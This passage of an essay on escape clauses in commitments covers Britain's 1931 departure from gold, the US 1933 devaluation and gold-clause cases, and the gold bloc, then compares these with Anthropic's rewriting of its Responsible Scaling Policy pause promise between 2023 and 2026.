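Parliament described the measure as a suspension, and some of those responsible meant it to be temporary. According to Morrison's *Shocking Intellectual Austerity* (2016), Harvey hoped it would delay a general election, which he expected the supporters of gold to lose. Instead, the National Government won a landslide in October.

In August Snowden had told the cabinet that leaving gold would halve workers' standard of living. The pound fell, but the hyperinflation that many officials expected did not follow. The Bank raised its rate to 6 percent as a precaution, then cut it in stages to 2 percent by July 1932. That year the government also set up a £150 million fund for trading in foreign currency, largely to stop the pound from rising. The economy's recovery weakened the argument for going back, and Britain never restored the old parity, so in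 substance it left the gold standard for good.

Investors could learn very little from the word "suspension", since Parliament had used it both for a promise it kept after 24 years and for one it abandoned. Britain had been at war in 1797 but was not in 1931. Bordo (2000), in *Comment on "Currency Crisis and Unemployment"*, says that rising unemployment was never a permitted reason. The remaining exception, for a financial crisis that the authorities had not caused, is doubtful and hard to apply to 1931. Although the crisis began abroad, in Vienna, Britain had made itself vulnerable by the exchange rate it chose in 1925.

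### Frozen bills in the City of London

Unemployment and the budget deficit had been growing since 1929, but the run on the pound did not start until mid-July 1931. Accominotti (2012), in *London Merchant Banks, the Central European Panic, and the Sterling Crisis*, traces the timing to merchant banks that had guaranteed the debts of German traders.

They did this through a document called an acceptance. Suppose a merchant in Argentina sold £1,000 of goods to an importer in Hamburg, who would pay in three months. For a fee, a London merchant bank promised to pay the £1,000 on the due date. The Argentine merchant could then sell that promise in London at once, for slightly less than £1,000. After three months, the importer paid the bank, and the bank paid whoever held the promise. The bank did not have to put up any money, so it could guarantee far more than its capital. At the end of 1930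 Kleinworts, one of the largest merchant banks, had guaranteed £18.1 million with capital and reserves of about £5.5 million.

Once Germany banned payments abroad, even a solvent importer in Hamburg could not send the £1,000, but the London bank still had to pay. Accominotti collected figures for 17 merchant banks from the Bank of England's archive and other records. On average, 47 percent of their outstanding guarantees were for debts frozen in Germany, Austria and Hungary. At eight of them, including the three largest, the frozen amount exceeded the bank's capital. Depositors withdrew money from the most exposed banks.

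Between 15 July and the suspension, the Bank of England supported them by buying £30 million of securities to put cash into the market and by lending against frozen German bills that it would normally have refused. Because this required more banknotes, the Treasury relaxed the legal limit on them, much as ministers had done in 1847 and 1857. Gold was already returning to Britain when the limit was relaxed in those years, but in 1931 it was leaving, so the Bank was supplying more pounds while foreigners were trying to exchange theirs for gold.

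Investors may have concluded that the Bank would put protecting its bankers ahead of defending the pound's parity. In Paris, the price of pounds for later delivery kept falling in August, although official purchases held up the price for immediate delivery. On 5 August Keynes wrote that Britain was "nearly certain" to leave gold.

Critics reply that the large commercial banks, which took most of the country's deposits, were never in danger, so Britain had no real banking crisis. Accominotti answers that those banks had invested 88 percent of their capital in acceptances, many of them guaranteed by the merchant banks, and had lent heavily to dealers who held more. This explains the danger convincingly. It is less certain that the Bank's rescue operations frightened investors, because the operations started on the same day as the German controls, and either could have moved the exchange rate.

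Large, diversified commercial banks did most of the American lending to Central Europe, while small specialised firms did most of the British lending. The same freeze therefore did more harm in London than in New York (Accominotti 2019, *International banking and transmission of the 1931 financial crisis*).

### Help from abroad

Eichengreen argues, in Morrison's summary, that the failure of international cooperation after the war made promises to stay on gold less believable and encouraged speculators to bet against them. This fits the early part of the crisis. Officer judges that international loans to Austria and Germany came too late, and London's claims there would not have frozen if those countries had not imposed controls.

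It fits Britain's case less well. The £50 million of credits in early August 1931 was more than ten times the £4.5 million of gold that France and Russia had sent in 1890, and more credits followed. Foreign help had ended the smaller runs on the pound in 1927 and 1929. But in 1931 the July losses alone had exceeded £50 million, and Officer notes that investors took the loans as a sign of weakness.

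New York bankers, including J. P. Morgan, also set terms, much as bankers had with Argentina in 1890. They would lend to the British government only if it acted on the budget. The defence of the pound therefore depended on a divided cabinet, and a Labour government could hardly accept the terms without splitting its party.

### Why Bank Rate stayed at 4.5 percent

Historians are still puzzled that the Bank of England did not raise its rate above 4.5 percent after July 1931. It had gone to 6 percent in the Baring crisis and 7 percent in 1907, and Germany went as high as 15 percent in 1931. Many foreigners concluded from the British rate that the Bank was not really trying to defend the pound.

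The political scientist Beth Simmons explains departures from gold by domestic politics, and counts Britain among the countries that left under left-wing governments unwilling to impose falling wages and prices. Morrison objects that the government in office on 21 September depended on the Conservatives, and that MacDonald and Snowden had destroyed their own Labour cabinet trying to keep Britain on gold. Morrison is right about the party labels, but domestic politics still mattered, since the Labour cabinet broke up over unemployment benefits.

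Eichengreen and Jeanne give a version that does not depend on which party was in power. They argue that the Bank was afraid of adding to unemployment, which already exceeded 20 percent, and that investors knew it. In their model the government compares the unemployment it could avoid by leaving gold with the cost of leaving. If u is unemployment above its normal level and C the cost of leaving, it minimises

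L = u² + δC

where δ is 1 if it leaves and 0 if it stays. Because unemployment enters as a square, each extra point hurts more than the last, so a government may tolerate a long rise and then suddenly give up. As in Mitchener and Weidenmier's comparison of bill rates, investors demand extra interest equal to the probability of a devaluation times its size. High unemployment makes devaluation more likely, which raises interest rates and causes more unemployment. Their estimates of the devaluation that investors expected fit this pattern. The expected fall in the pound was only about 1 percent at the start of 1931, though unemployment had been climbing for a year, and then shot up in August.

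They admit that no document shows the Bank refusing to raise its rate because of unemployment. Their strongest evidence is Norman's testimony to the Macmillan Committee in 1930 that lower rates in previous years would have meant less unemployment. But Norman also said that international considerations came first, and Morrison cites the same testimony to argue that the Bank would never have risked the gold standard to create jobs.

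Bordo is also sceptical. He asks what had changed since 1925, when the authorities accepted high unemployment for the sake of the old parity. He also asks why the National Government should have been so worried about unemployment, and why the Bank did not cut its rate as soon as it was free to. He thinks the overvalued pound, the budget deficit and the European banking crisis may be enough to explain the run, but he finds no convincing explanation of why the Bank stopped raising its rate after July.

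Morrison argues that the people in charge had different theories of the crisis. Norman trusted the traditional remedy of raising interest rates and thought a rate of 7 or 8 percent might be necessary. Harvey believed that foreigners feared for their capital and cared little about interest, so a big rise would only look like panic. He wanted a balanced budget, and used the credits and the Bank's warnings to push politicians towards one. When Norman fell ill, Harvey's view prevailed.

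Simple arithmetic gives Harvey some support. Raising the rate from 4.5 to 8 percent would have earned a foreign investor an extra 0.9 percent over three months. If the investor saw a one in ten chance of a 20 percent devaluation in that time, the expected loss was 2 percent. The expected loss was smaller in early July, when hardly anyone expected a devaluation, and Morrison cites estimates that a two-point rise might have stopped the outflow. Norman's remedy could therefore have worked in July but failed by September. However, Norman raised the rate by only two points while he was in charge, and his return to the Bank on 5 August coincided with the near-panic.

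Other reasons probably mattered too. Accominotti notes that a high rate would have driven business away from the merchant banks and made the government's short-term debt more expensive just as it was trying to cut the deficit. Morrison's account is most useful for explaining what came next. Policymakers wrongly believed that leaving gold meant runaway inflation, so they did not choose to float the pound in September. They discovered afterwards that they could manage with a floating pound, and then did not want to go back to gold.

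### How an escape clause can invite a run

A run on a currency can result from a government's policies, or partly from people expecting a run. In the standard model of the first kind, which Paul Krugman published in 1979, a government creates money steadily while promising a fixed exchange rate. People exchange the extra money for the central bank's reserves, so the promise is bound to fail, and speculators buy the last reserves shortly before they would have run out. Obstfeld (1994), in *The Logic of Currency Crises*, argues that this overlooks the government's choices, such as borrowing reserves or raising interest rates. A government gives up the fixed rate when defending it would do more harm than abandoning it. Investors' doubts can add to that harm, for example when they demand higher interest and so make the government's debt more expensive. This can cause a crisis that would not have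 happened if investors had stayed calm.

Suppose, for illustration, that leaving gold would do a government 10 units of harm, mostly to its reputation, and that a shock such as a banking crisis abroad means staying would do 7. If investors trust the government to stay, it stays, because 7 is less than 10. If they doubt it, they withdraw gold and demand higher interest, which raises the harm from staying by 5, to 12, and the government leaves. Investors turn out to be right in both cases, even though the country and the shock are the same.

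With these numbers, a government stays on gold if a shock costs less than 5, even if investors doubt it will, and any government leaves if the shock costs more than 10. In between, the outcome depends on what investors expect.

An escape clause lowers the cost of leaving, since a government that uses it properly has not broken its word. Suppose that leaving would cost 13 without a clause and 10 with one. Without the clause, the doubted government in the example would stay, because staying would cost it 12. People who had bet against it would lose money, and others would have less reason to copy them. The clause therefore exposes the government to a run that it would otherwise have survived. In return, it offers some relief in a real disaster, since a government facing a shock of 12 can leave at a cost of 10.

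Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, models a country where workers and firms agree wages in advance. If they expect a devaluation, they set higher wages to offset the higher prices it would bring. If the exchange rate then stays fixed, those wages put people out of work, which gives the government a reason to devalue.

In one of his numerical examples, a government devalues about 13 percent of the time when people expect it to use the clause sparingly. With the same penalty for devaluing, it does so about 45 percent of the time when people expect it to devalue often. On his scale, where higher numbers are worse for society, the clause scores 1.90 if people expect restraint and 2.65 if they don't, while a fixed rate with no exceptions scores 2.16. The clause is therefore better than a rigid promise here only if people trust the government to use it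 rarely, and the government cannot choose what people expect. In another example, where the government is less willing to accommodate high wages and less tempted to create surprise inflation, only one outcome is possible and the clause works as intended.

Obstfeld was writing about European exchange rates around 1990, when a government that devalued did not promise to reverse the devaluation. The gold standard's escape clause required a return to the old parity, so people who believed in the return had less reason to sell the currency. By 1931 such a return was harder to believe in, because investors had seen France return at a fifth of the old parity and Germany replace its currency.

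Bernanke raises the possibility that the worldwide monetary collapse that began in 1931 was a jump from one equilibrium, or self-consistent set of expectations and policies, to a worse one. The evidence for Britain is mixed. Doubt clearly made it harder to stay on gold, because each leaked warning and rumour drained the reserves further. But the shock was so severe, with a fifth of insured workers unemployed, a large budget deficit and several merchant banks close to failure, that the government might have left gold even if investors had trusted it.

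## Leaving gold by choice: the United States in 1933 and the countries that stayed

Britain left gold in 1931 because the Bank of England could no longer support the pound, but the United States left in 1933 while it held more gold than any other country. Its new president, Franklin Roosevelt, could probably have kept the old parity once he had dealt with a run on the banks, but he wanted prices to rise. France and several of its neighbours stayed on gold until 1935 or 1936, and most of them recovered from the Depression later than the countries that had left earlier.

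### From the bank holiday to $35 gold

American banks had faced runs for a month when Roosevelt took office in March 1933. He declared a bank holiday, which shut every bank in the country for several days, and restricted gold exports and dealings in foreign currency. A government planning to return to gold would have done much the same. On 5 April he ordered people and businesses to sell their gold to the government within three weeks, at the existing price of $20.67 an ounce.

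*The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933* (Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin, 2015) traces how the emergency measures turned into a devaluation. On 19 April Roosevelt told reporters that the government would stop nearly all gold exports. "The whole problem before us is to raise commodity prices", he said. He wanted higher prices chiefly to help farmers, who had been struggling for more than a decade. The dollar fell by 9.8 percent against the pound in a day.

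For the next nine months the official price stayed at $20.67, although nobody could buy gold at that price. In May Congress allowed the president to raise the price as far as $41.34, which would have halved the dollar's gold value. In the autumn the government began paying more for newly mined gold, following a plan by George Warren, a Cornell professor. It paid $29.01 an ounce on 21 October and $34.06 by the end of December. On 31 January 1934 Roosevelt fixed the price at $35, which made a dollar worth 59 percent of its old weight in gold.

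### The gold clauses

Devaluation alone would have ruined many borrowers. Most federal debt, and many railway bonds and mortgages, contained a gold clause, which promised payment in gold coin of a stated weight. The government estimated these debts at $120 billion, of which private borrowers owed $100 billion. National income was about $66 billion. With gold at $35 an ounce, a borrower who owed $1,000 under such a clause would have had to pay $1,693 while still earning ordinary dollars.

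Congress therefore cancelled the gold clauses in both existing and new contracts on 5 June 1933. The government denied that this was a repudiation. It argued that gold payments had already stopped and that Congress had only made clear that a creditor could not choose the kind of money he received.

Creditors sued, and the Supreme Court heard four cases in January 1935. According to Law & Liberty's *Abandoning Gold and the Constitution?*, many financial analysts had predicted a catastrophic crisis if the government lost. The government won all four in February by five votes to four. In the private cases, the majority held that Congress could override contracts that interfered with its constitutional power to regulate the value of money.

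The case about the government's own bonds was harder. The majority held that Congress could not use its power over money to cancel a promise it had made under its power to borrow, so the cancellation was unconstitutional. But it awarded the bondholder nothing. Because the government had also banned private holdings of gold, he would have had to sell any gold the Treasury paid him straight back at $20.67 an ounce. Justice James McReynolds, speaking for the four dissenters, said, "Shame and humiliation are upon us now."

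### Suspension or breach

The suspension was doubtful under the old rule, which might excuse one during a banking panic if the monetary authorities had not caused the panic. Many historians blame the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, for turning a recession into a depression. The return to gold at a lower parity was a clearer breach, and Bordo and Schwartz say that the devaluation "flouted" the rule. The United States also cancelled claims to gold, going further than Argentina, whose 1899 devaluation left foreign bondholders with theirs.

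There is a reasonable defence, however. Prices had fallen so far that a dollar still bought more in 1934 than in 1929, so creditors who lost 41 percent measured in gold lost much less in goods, and some gained. Paying them 69 percent more dollars would have given them a windfall that neither they nor their borrowers expected when they signed. Although the episode was still a breach under the contingent rule, Edwards and colleagues think lenders may have seen it as an excusable default, the kind that Grossman and Van Huyck's model allows when everyone can see that circumstances are bad.

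### What the breach did to borrowing costs

Yields on Treasury bonds hardly moved in 1933. In the three years before Congress cancelled the gold clauses, investors applied for 5.2 times as much Treasury debt as was on offer, and in the three years after, 5.9 times as much. After allowing for the type and size of each issue, Edwards and colleagues found no significant change. Most holders of the affected bonds also kept lending. In October 1933 the Treasury called in $1.9 billion of First World War bonds, and by the following April investors had exchanged 91 percent of them for new bonds without a gold clause. Across all such offers, cancelling the clause reduced the share that investors exchanged by about seven percentage points.

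Edwards and colleagues also compared the yields of older bonds, which had the gold clause, with those of new bonds, which did not. The yields were equal until the devaluation. The older bonds then yielded about 5 basis points less, and the gap widened to about 9 while the Court was considering the cases. It was still about 8 after the ruling, even though the clause was legally worthless. Some investors may have hoped that the Court would reverse itself, as it had over the greenbacks in 1871, or that the country would return to the old parity.

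This gap is a poor measure of what the breach cost the Treasury. Neither kind of bond paid gold any longer, so a general loss of trust would have raised both yields together and left the gap unchanged. The steady level of Treasury yields is better evidence, but it may also understate the cost. In the months after June 1933, yields on British, French and Swiss bonds that paid in dollars in New York fell by several percentage points, to around zero. Edwards and colleagues interpret this as a flight to safer borrowers. If they are right, Treasury yields might also have fallen had Congress left the clauses alone. But it is strange that investors would flee to Britain, which had left gold in 1931, and Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the episode remain a puzzle.

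The United States also had an unusual advantage as a borrower, because Americans held most of its debt and could no longer legally hold gold instead. *Original Sin and the Great Depression* (Bordo and Meissner, 2020) uses bond prices from many countries and finds that investors generally demanded a higher risk premium on public debt when a country's currency depreciated. It also finds that foreign-currency debt influenced governments' exchange-rate decisions, presumably because each fall in the currency made that debt harder to repay.

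### The countries that stayed

Belgium devalued in March 1935. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland held out until September 1936, five years after Britain left, and Poland until October. Italy imposed exchange controls in 1934 and devalued in October 1936.

The countries that stayed on gold did not have the best records of keeping their word. Eichengreen and Sachs (1984) point out in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* that the countries that worked hardest to restore their pre-war parities in the 1920s were the least hesitant to devalue in the 1930s. Countries that had been through inflation and returned to gold at a lower parity held on to the new one. In France, neither the public nor the politicians would consider another devaluation before 1936.

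Switzerland had returned to gold at its pre-war parity, so memories of inflation are a weaker explanation for its decision to stay. Bordo, Helbling and James (2006), in *Swiss Exchange Rate Policy in the 1930s*, attribute that decision to the difficulty of changing the exchange rate in a democracy and to divisions between interest groups. Their simulations suggest that Swiss output in 1935 would have been about 18 percent higher if the country had devalued with Britain in 1931, and about 15 percent higher if it had devalued in 1933.

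Germany and Hungary kept their official parities throughout, but only because they had restricted payments abroad since July 1931. Exchange controls could stop gold from leaving without freeing a government to expand the money supply. Mitchener and Wandschneider, in *Capital Controls and Recovery from the Financial Crisis of the 1930s*, found that controls slowed the loss of gold for a year but did not bring a faster recovery than leaving gold and letting the currency float.

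### Did leaving early bring recovery?

Eichengreen and Sachs compared ten European countries between 1929 and 1935. They left out the United States because the Depression had largely begun there, and stopped at 1935 because by the end of 1936 no country was still on gold to serve as a comparison. For each country they took the gold value of its currency in 1935, as a percentage of its 1929 value, and industrial production on the same scale. The line that best fits the ten points is

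industrial production = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value of the currency

A country that had not devalued, with a gold value of 100, would be producing about 85 percent of its 1929 output, while one whose currency had fallen to 59, as Britain's had, would be producing about 113 percent. The relationship is statistically significant even with so few countries and accounts for a little over half of the variation among them.

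They found several reasons for it. Devaluation raised prices faster than wages, which made production more profitable. It also made exports cheaper abroad and let central banks cut interest rates without worrying about losing gold. On average, the countries that devalued gained gold compared with those that stayed.

Ten points on a graph cannot prove that devaluation caused recovery, since healthier economies might have been the ones that chose to devalue. Eichengreen and Sachs reply that devaluation came before recovery in every case, and that growing countries were attracting gold and so had no pressure to leave the gold standard. They add that attitudes to gold depended on events in the 1920s, before the Depression.

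Later researchers have mostly supported them. Bouscasse (2021), in *Canst Thou Beggar Thy Neighbour?*, compared countries that devalued in 1931 with countries that waited until 1936, and found that a 30 percent devaluation raised industrial production by 6 percent over three years. Bouscasse also used changes in forward exchange rates (prices agreed now for currency delivered later) around policy announcements to isolate devaluations that markets had not foreseen, and estimated a gain of 14 percent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though both estimates are well above zero.

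*The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* (Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke, 2023) looks for the mechanism in a larger group of countries by estimating the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a firm borrows at 5 percent and expects prices to fall by 10 percent, its real rate is 15 percent, and it has good reason to put off building a factory. In ten countries other than the United States, the real rate fell by an average of 8.4 percentage points in the year after they left gold, and higher expected inflation accounted for 7.8 of those points. In the countries that left in late 1931, the real rate fell from about 17 percent to about 10 percent within months, while in those that stayed it rose from about 13 to 14 percent.

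Ellison and colleagues have thinner evidence on output, with usable monthly figures for only seven of the twelve countries whose departures they could study closely. Britain recovered slowly, and Canadian industrial production kept falling for a year. American production rebounded far more strongly than any other country's, and they warn against generalising from it. Leaving gold seems to have made recovery possible without guaranteeing it. The early leavers were slow to use their new freedom, and the money supply in countries that tied their currencies to the pound barely changed in 1932.

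Lennard and Paker (2024), in *Devaluation, exports, and recovery from the Great Depression*, found that leaving gold cut unemployment in Britain's export industries by 2.7 percentage points relative to other industries. Countries that left may therefore have recovered by taking customers from their neighbours, in which case those that stayed did badly partly because others had left.

Eichengreen and Sachs thought the devaluations hurt the countries that stayed on gold. A devaluation raises the value of a central bank's gold in its own currency, so the bank can issue more money. If it issues enough, interest rates fall everywhere and some gold flows abroad, which may help the neighbours more than the lost trade hurts them. But the countries that devalued had gained gold, so they cannot have issued enough for this to happen. Bouscasse fitted a model of many countries to trade data and found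 that the harm to neighbours was small. Countries that devalued did not import less, and after a few years they imported more. If this is right, France's slump was due much more to its own decision to stay on gold than to Britain's decision to leave.

### A durable promise and a good one

France and Switzerland kept their promise to convert currency into gold for longer after 1931 than Britain and the United States did, and doing so meant years of falling prices and lost output. Convertibility had been useful because it prevented governments from printing too much money, but the danger in the early 1930s was too little money. The escape clause, which let a country suspend convertibility if it later returned at the old parity, did not help, because that return would have made the deflation worse.

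A large gold reserve let a country stay on the gold standard but had little bearing on whether it should. In Eichengreen and Jeanne's model of Britain in 1931, a government leaves when unemployment does more harm than leaving would. The United States had very high unemployment, and leaving did it relatively little harm because it owed its debts in its own currency, mostly to its own citizens. Its financial strength made its promise to stay on gold believable, but also reduced the harm from breaking it. A weaker country with debts in foreign currency might have had to stay on gold longer and suffered more as a result.

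The United States broke its promise but was still able to make another. The new price of $35 an ounce lasted until 1971, while the parity that France set in 1928 and defended stubbornly lasted eight years. However, the new promise was narrower, because American citizens could not exchange dollars for gold.

Countries also did damage by leaving without coordination. Each devaluation led speculators to look for the next country likely to devalue, and central banks that feared losses on foreign currencies exchanged them for gold, which left less gold to support the world's money. *Relaxing the External Constraint* found that depreciation was necessary for recovery policies when governments did not coordinate, but that it also made exchange rates more variable and harder to predict. Eichengreen and Sachs argue that if all countries had devalued together and issued more money against their revalued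 gold, interest rates would have fallen everywhere and no country would have gained at another's expense.

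## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–2026

Countries that left gold in the 1930s hurt one another by leaving separately. AI developers also have a coordination problem, because a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a rival. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, promised in September 2023 to stop building more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and made its strongest restraints depend on what its competitors do. This is the best-documented case of an AI restraint promise meeting competitive pressure. However, Anthropic is a company, not a state. It made the promise voluntarily, had no treaty partner, and could change the terms by publishing a new version of its policy.

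### The promise and its exceptions

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level required stricter security and stricter controls on use. Anthropic committed to pause whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet those requirements. Because the pause was tied to capability thresholds rather than a compute cap, it covered gains from better algorithms as well as from more computing power.

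Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower a model's safety level if defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find, but not because other companies' models were equally dangerous. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The policy contained an escape clause for an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its own limits if AI would help in the defence. The clause was close to the gold standard's wartime trigger, since such an emergency would be rare and come from outside.

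The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. It would then also press the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could trigger the exception just by being careless. This trigger was more like a fall in export prices than a war, because it was likely to happen often and would be hard for outsiders to check.

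The idea of such a clause came partly from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and later joined Anthropic, quotes its 2023 advice in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). METR suggested that a company might carry on if it thought its rivals' work unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else. But the company should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. That would have made the clause embarrassing to use. British ministers faced a similar embarrassment when they had to ask Parliament to excuse them after 1847. The quoted passage set no condition for returning to the old limits.

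Anthropic made smaller changes too. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between its main rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing the latest round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May it still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It introduced the level 3 safeguards that month, although it was unsure whether its models needed them. Anthropic therefore kept the promise the one time it applied, and later described the burden as reasonable.

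### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic moved protection against theft by hostile states from the commitments to the recommendations, but kept the level 3 safeguards in force. It replaced the pause with a public list of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months explaining how dangerous it thought its models were and why it was going ahead.

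The main reason it gave was that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But longer laboratory studies didn't show that the risk was high, and more powerful models had come out by the time they finished. Governments had also been slow to act, and one company might have been unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, which judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

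Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he felt enormous pressure under the old policy to find that models fell short of the upper thresholds, because declaring that one had been crossed would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, which could have been extremely damaging. He thinks the company made no unreasonable calls. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, so the promise was about to become harder to keep.

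This looks like time inconsistency, unless Anthropic had learnt something new since it made the promise. Karnofsky says that neither a high current risk nor a recent discovery about politics prompted the change, and that he had pushed for it for about a year. But he also says the company had learnt how hard it is to write a good binding commitment, which is new information of a kind. The people making the decision had also partly changed, since Karnofsky joined the staff full-time only in January 2025.

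Anthropic could have kept the old policy and invoked its exception when the time came. Karnofsky decided against this because two incompatible plans would have confused the staff. He also expected the evidence of danger to remain ambiguous, so invoking the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient. British ministers had kept the Bank of England's note limit, suspending it in a panic and applying it again afterward, whereas Anthropic rewrote its rule before any emergency had occurred.

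### When Anthropic must now delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Appendix A lists three situations in which the company has obligations because of its competitors. Two of them use the term "highly capable", which means that a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic can cross that threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is for it to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If a normal year of progress triples computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a model's effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold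 in a year.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
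| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under an ordinary escape clause, a party keeps its promise unless something exceptional happens. Under its current policy, Anthropic must delay only if something exceptional happens, and only once it has clear or strong evidence of it. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and might lower them if competitors were lax. It now starts from a lower level and raises it only if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead. It is as if the Bank of England had promised to pay gold only when it could prove that every other central bank was doing so.

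The gap is widest in a close race. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models, and one competitor cannot show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic does not have to delay, because it is not ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. More competitors make a delay less likely. If there were five, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all five could do so would be about 33 percent. Competitors also have reasons to keep their methods secret, and that alone could deprive Anthropic of the evidence it needs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

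Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases, and in version 3.4 the company says that it would "strongly consider" doing so. But this is discretion in Kydland and Prescott's sense, so a competitor deciding whether to slow down cannot count on a pause.

If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because others' systems would pose the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the directors. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information. These safeguards are useful, but the company's own officers decide whether a model is highly capable, and the trustees may not be an independent check. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), judges the Trust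 a good governance body rather than a safety body, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In 2023 Anthropic had specifically refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own.

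Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admits that the company gave people the impression that it had bound itself, and takes responsibility for much of the change. His defence is fair for the policy's wording after October 2024, but weaker for the first version, where the exception covered only an extreme emergency.

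Williams and Freund were negative about the change at first and became more favourable. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because admitting the danger in a Risk Report will cause less of a scandal than breaking the old promise would have. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding transparency, since eleven have adopted similar frameworks and many copied Anthropic's. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a promise it would not keep. They welcome the reports, especially because these cover models used internally before release.

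They reject keeping the promise and using the exception, because Anthropic would then have had a reason to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk even when it was adding a lot. Anthropic still has that incentive under the new policy, which lets it justify going ahead on those grounds, but it must now publish the argument and get the board and the Trust to approve it. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They think the company should push harder for regulation if the problem really is collective.

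### The threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's research threshold became an issue less than nine months after the rewrite, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive drafts of Anthropic's prospectus. In the 2 November draft, the company said that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November, in a document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In the 10 November draft, it said that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not by what it had observed in current ones.

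METR, which had seen the unpublished evidence, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than twofold, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. Most of the researchers at both organisations who had worked on the question leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

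Outsiders could check little of this. In a second report, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Race pressure therefore weakened verification as well as restraint. The Bank of England, by contrast, had published its accounts every week.

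Anthropic did not pause in response. It said that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more reports. Two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The policy lists measures for this stage, including ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical AI development, and an outside review, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop building models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that it had finished one of these measures on 6 October, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

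Appendix A did not clearly oblige Anthropic to delay either. Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others during the third quarter, so clear evidence of a secure lead would have been hard to find. Anthropic also applies "highly capable" to individual models, but it had declared the threshold met based on a general trend and models it had not yet finished. It could still argue that it would "imminently develop" such a model, but the prospectus gave no date and named no model.

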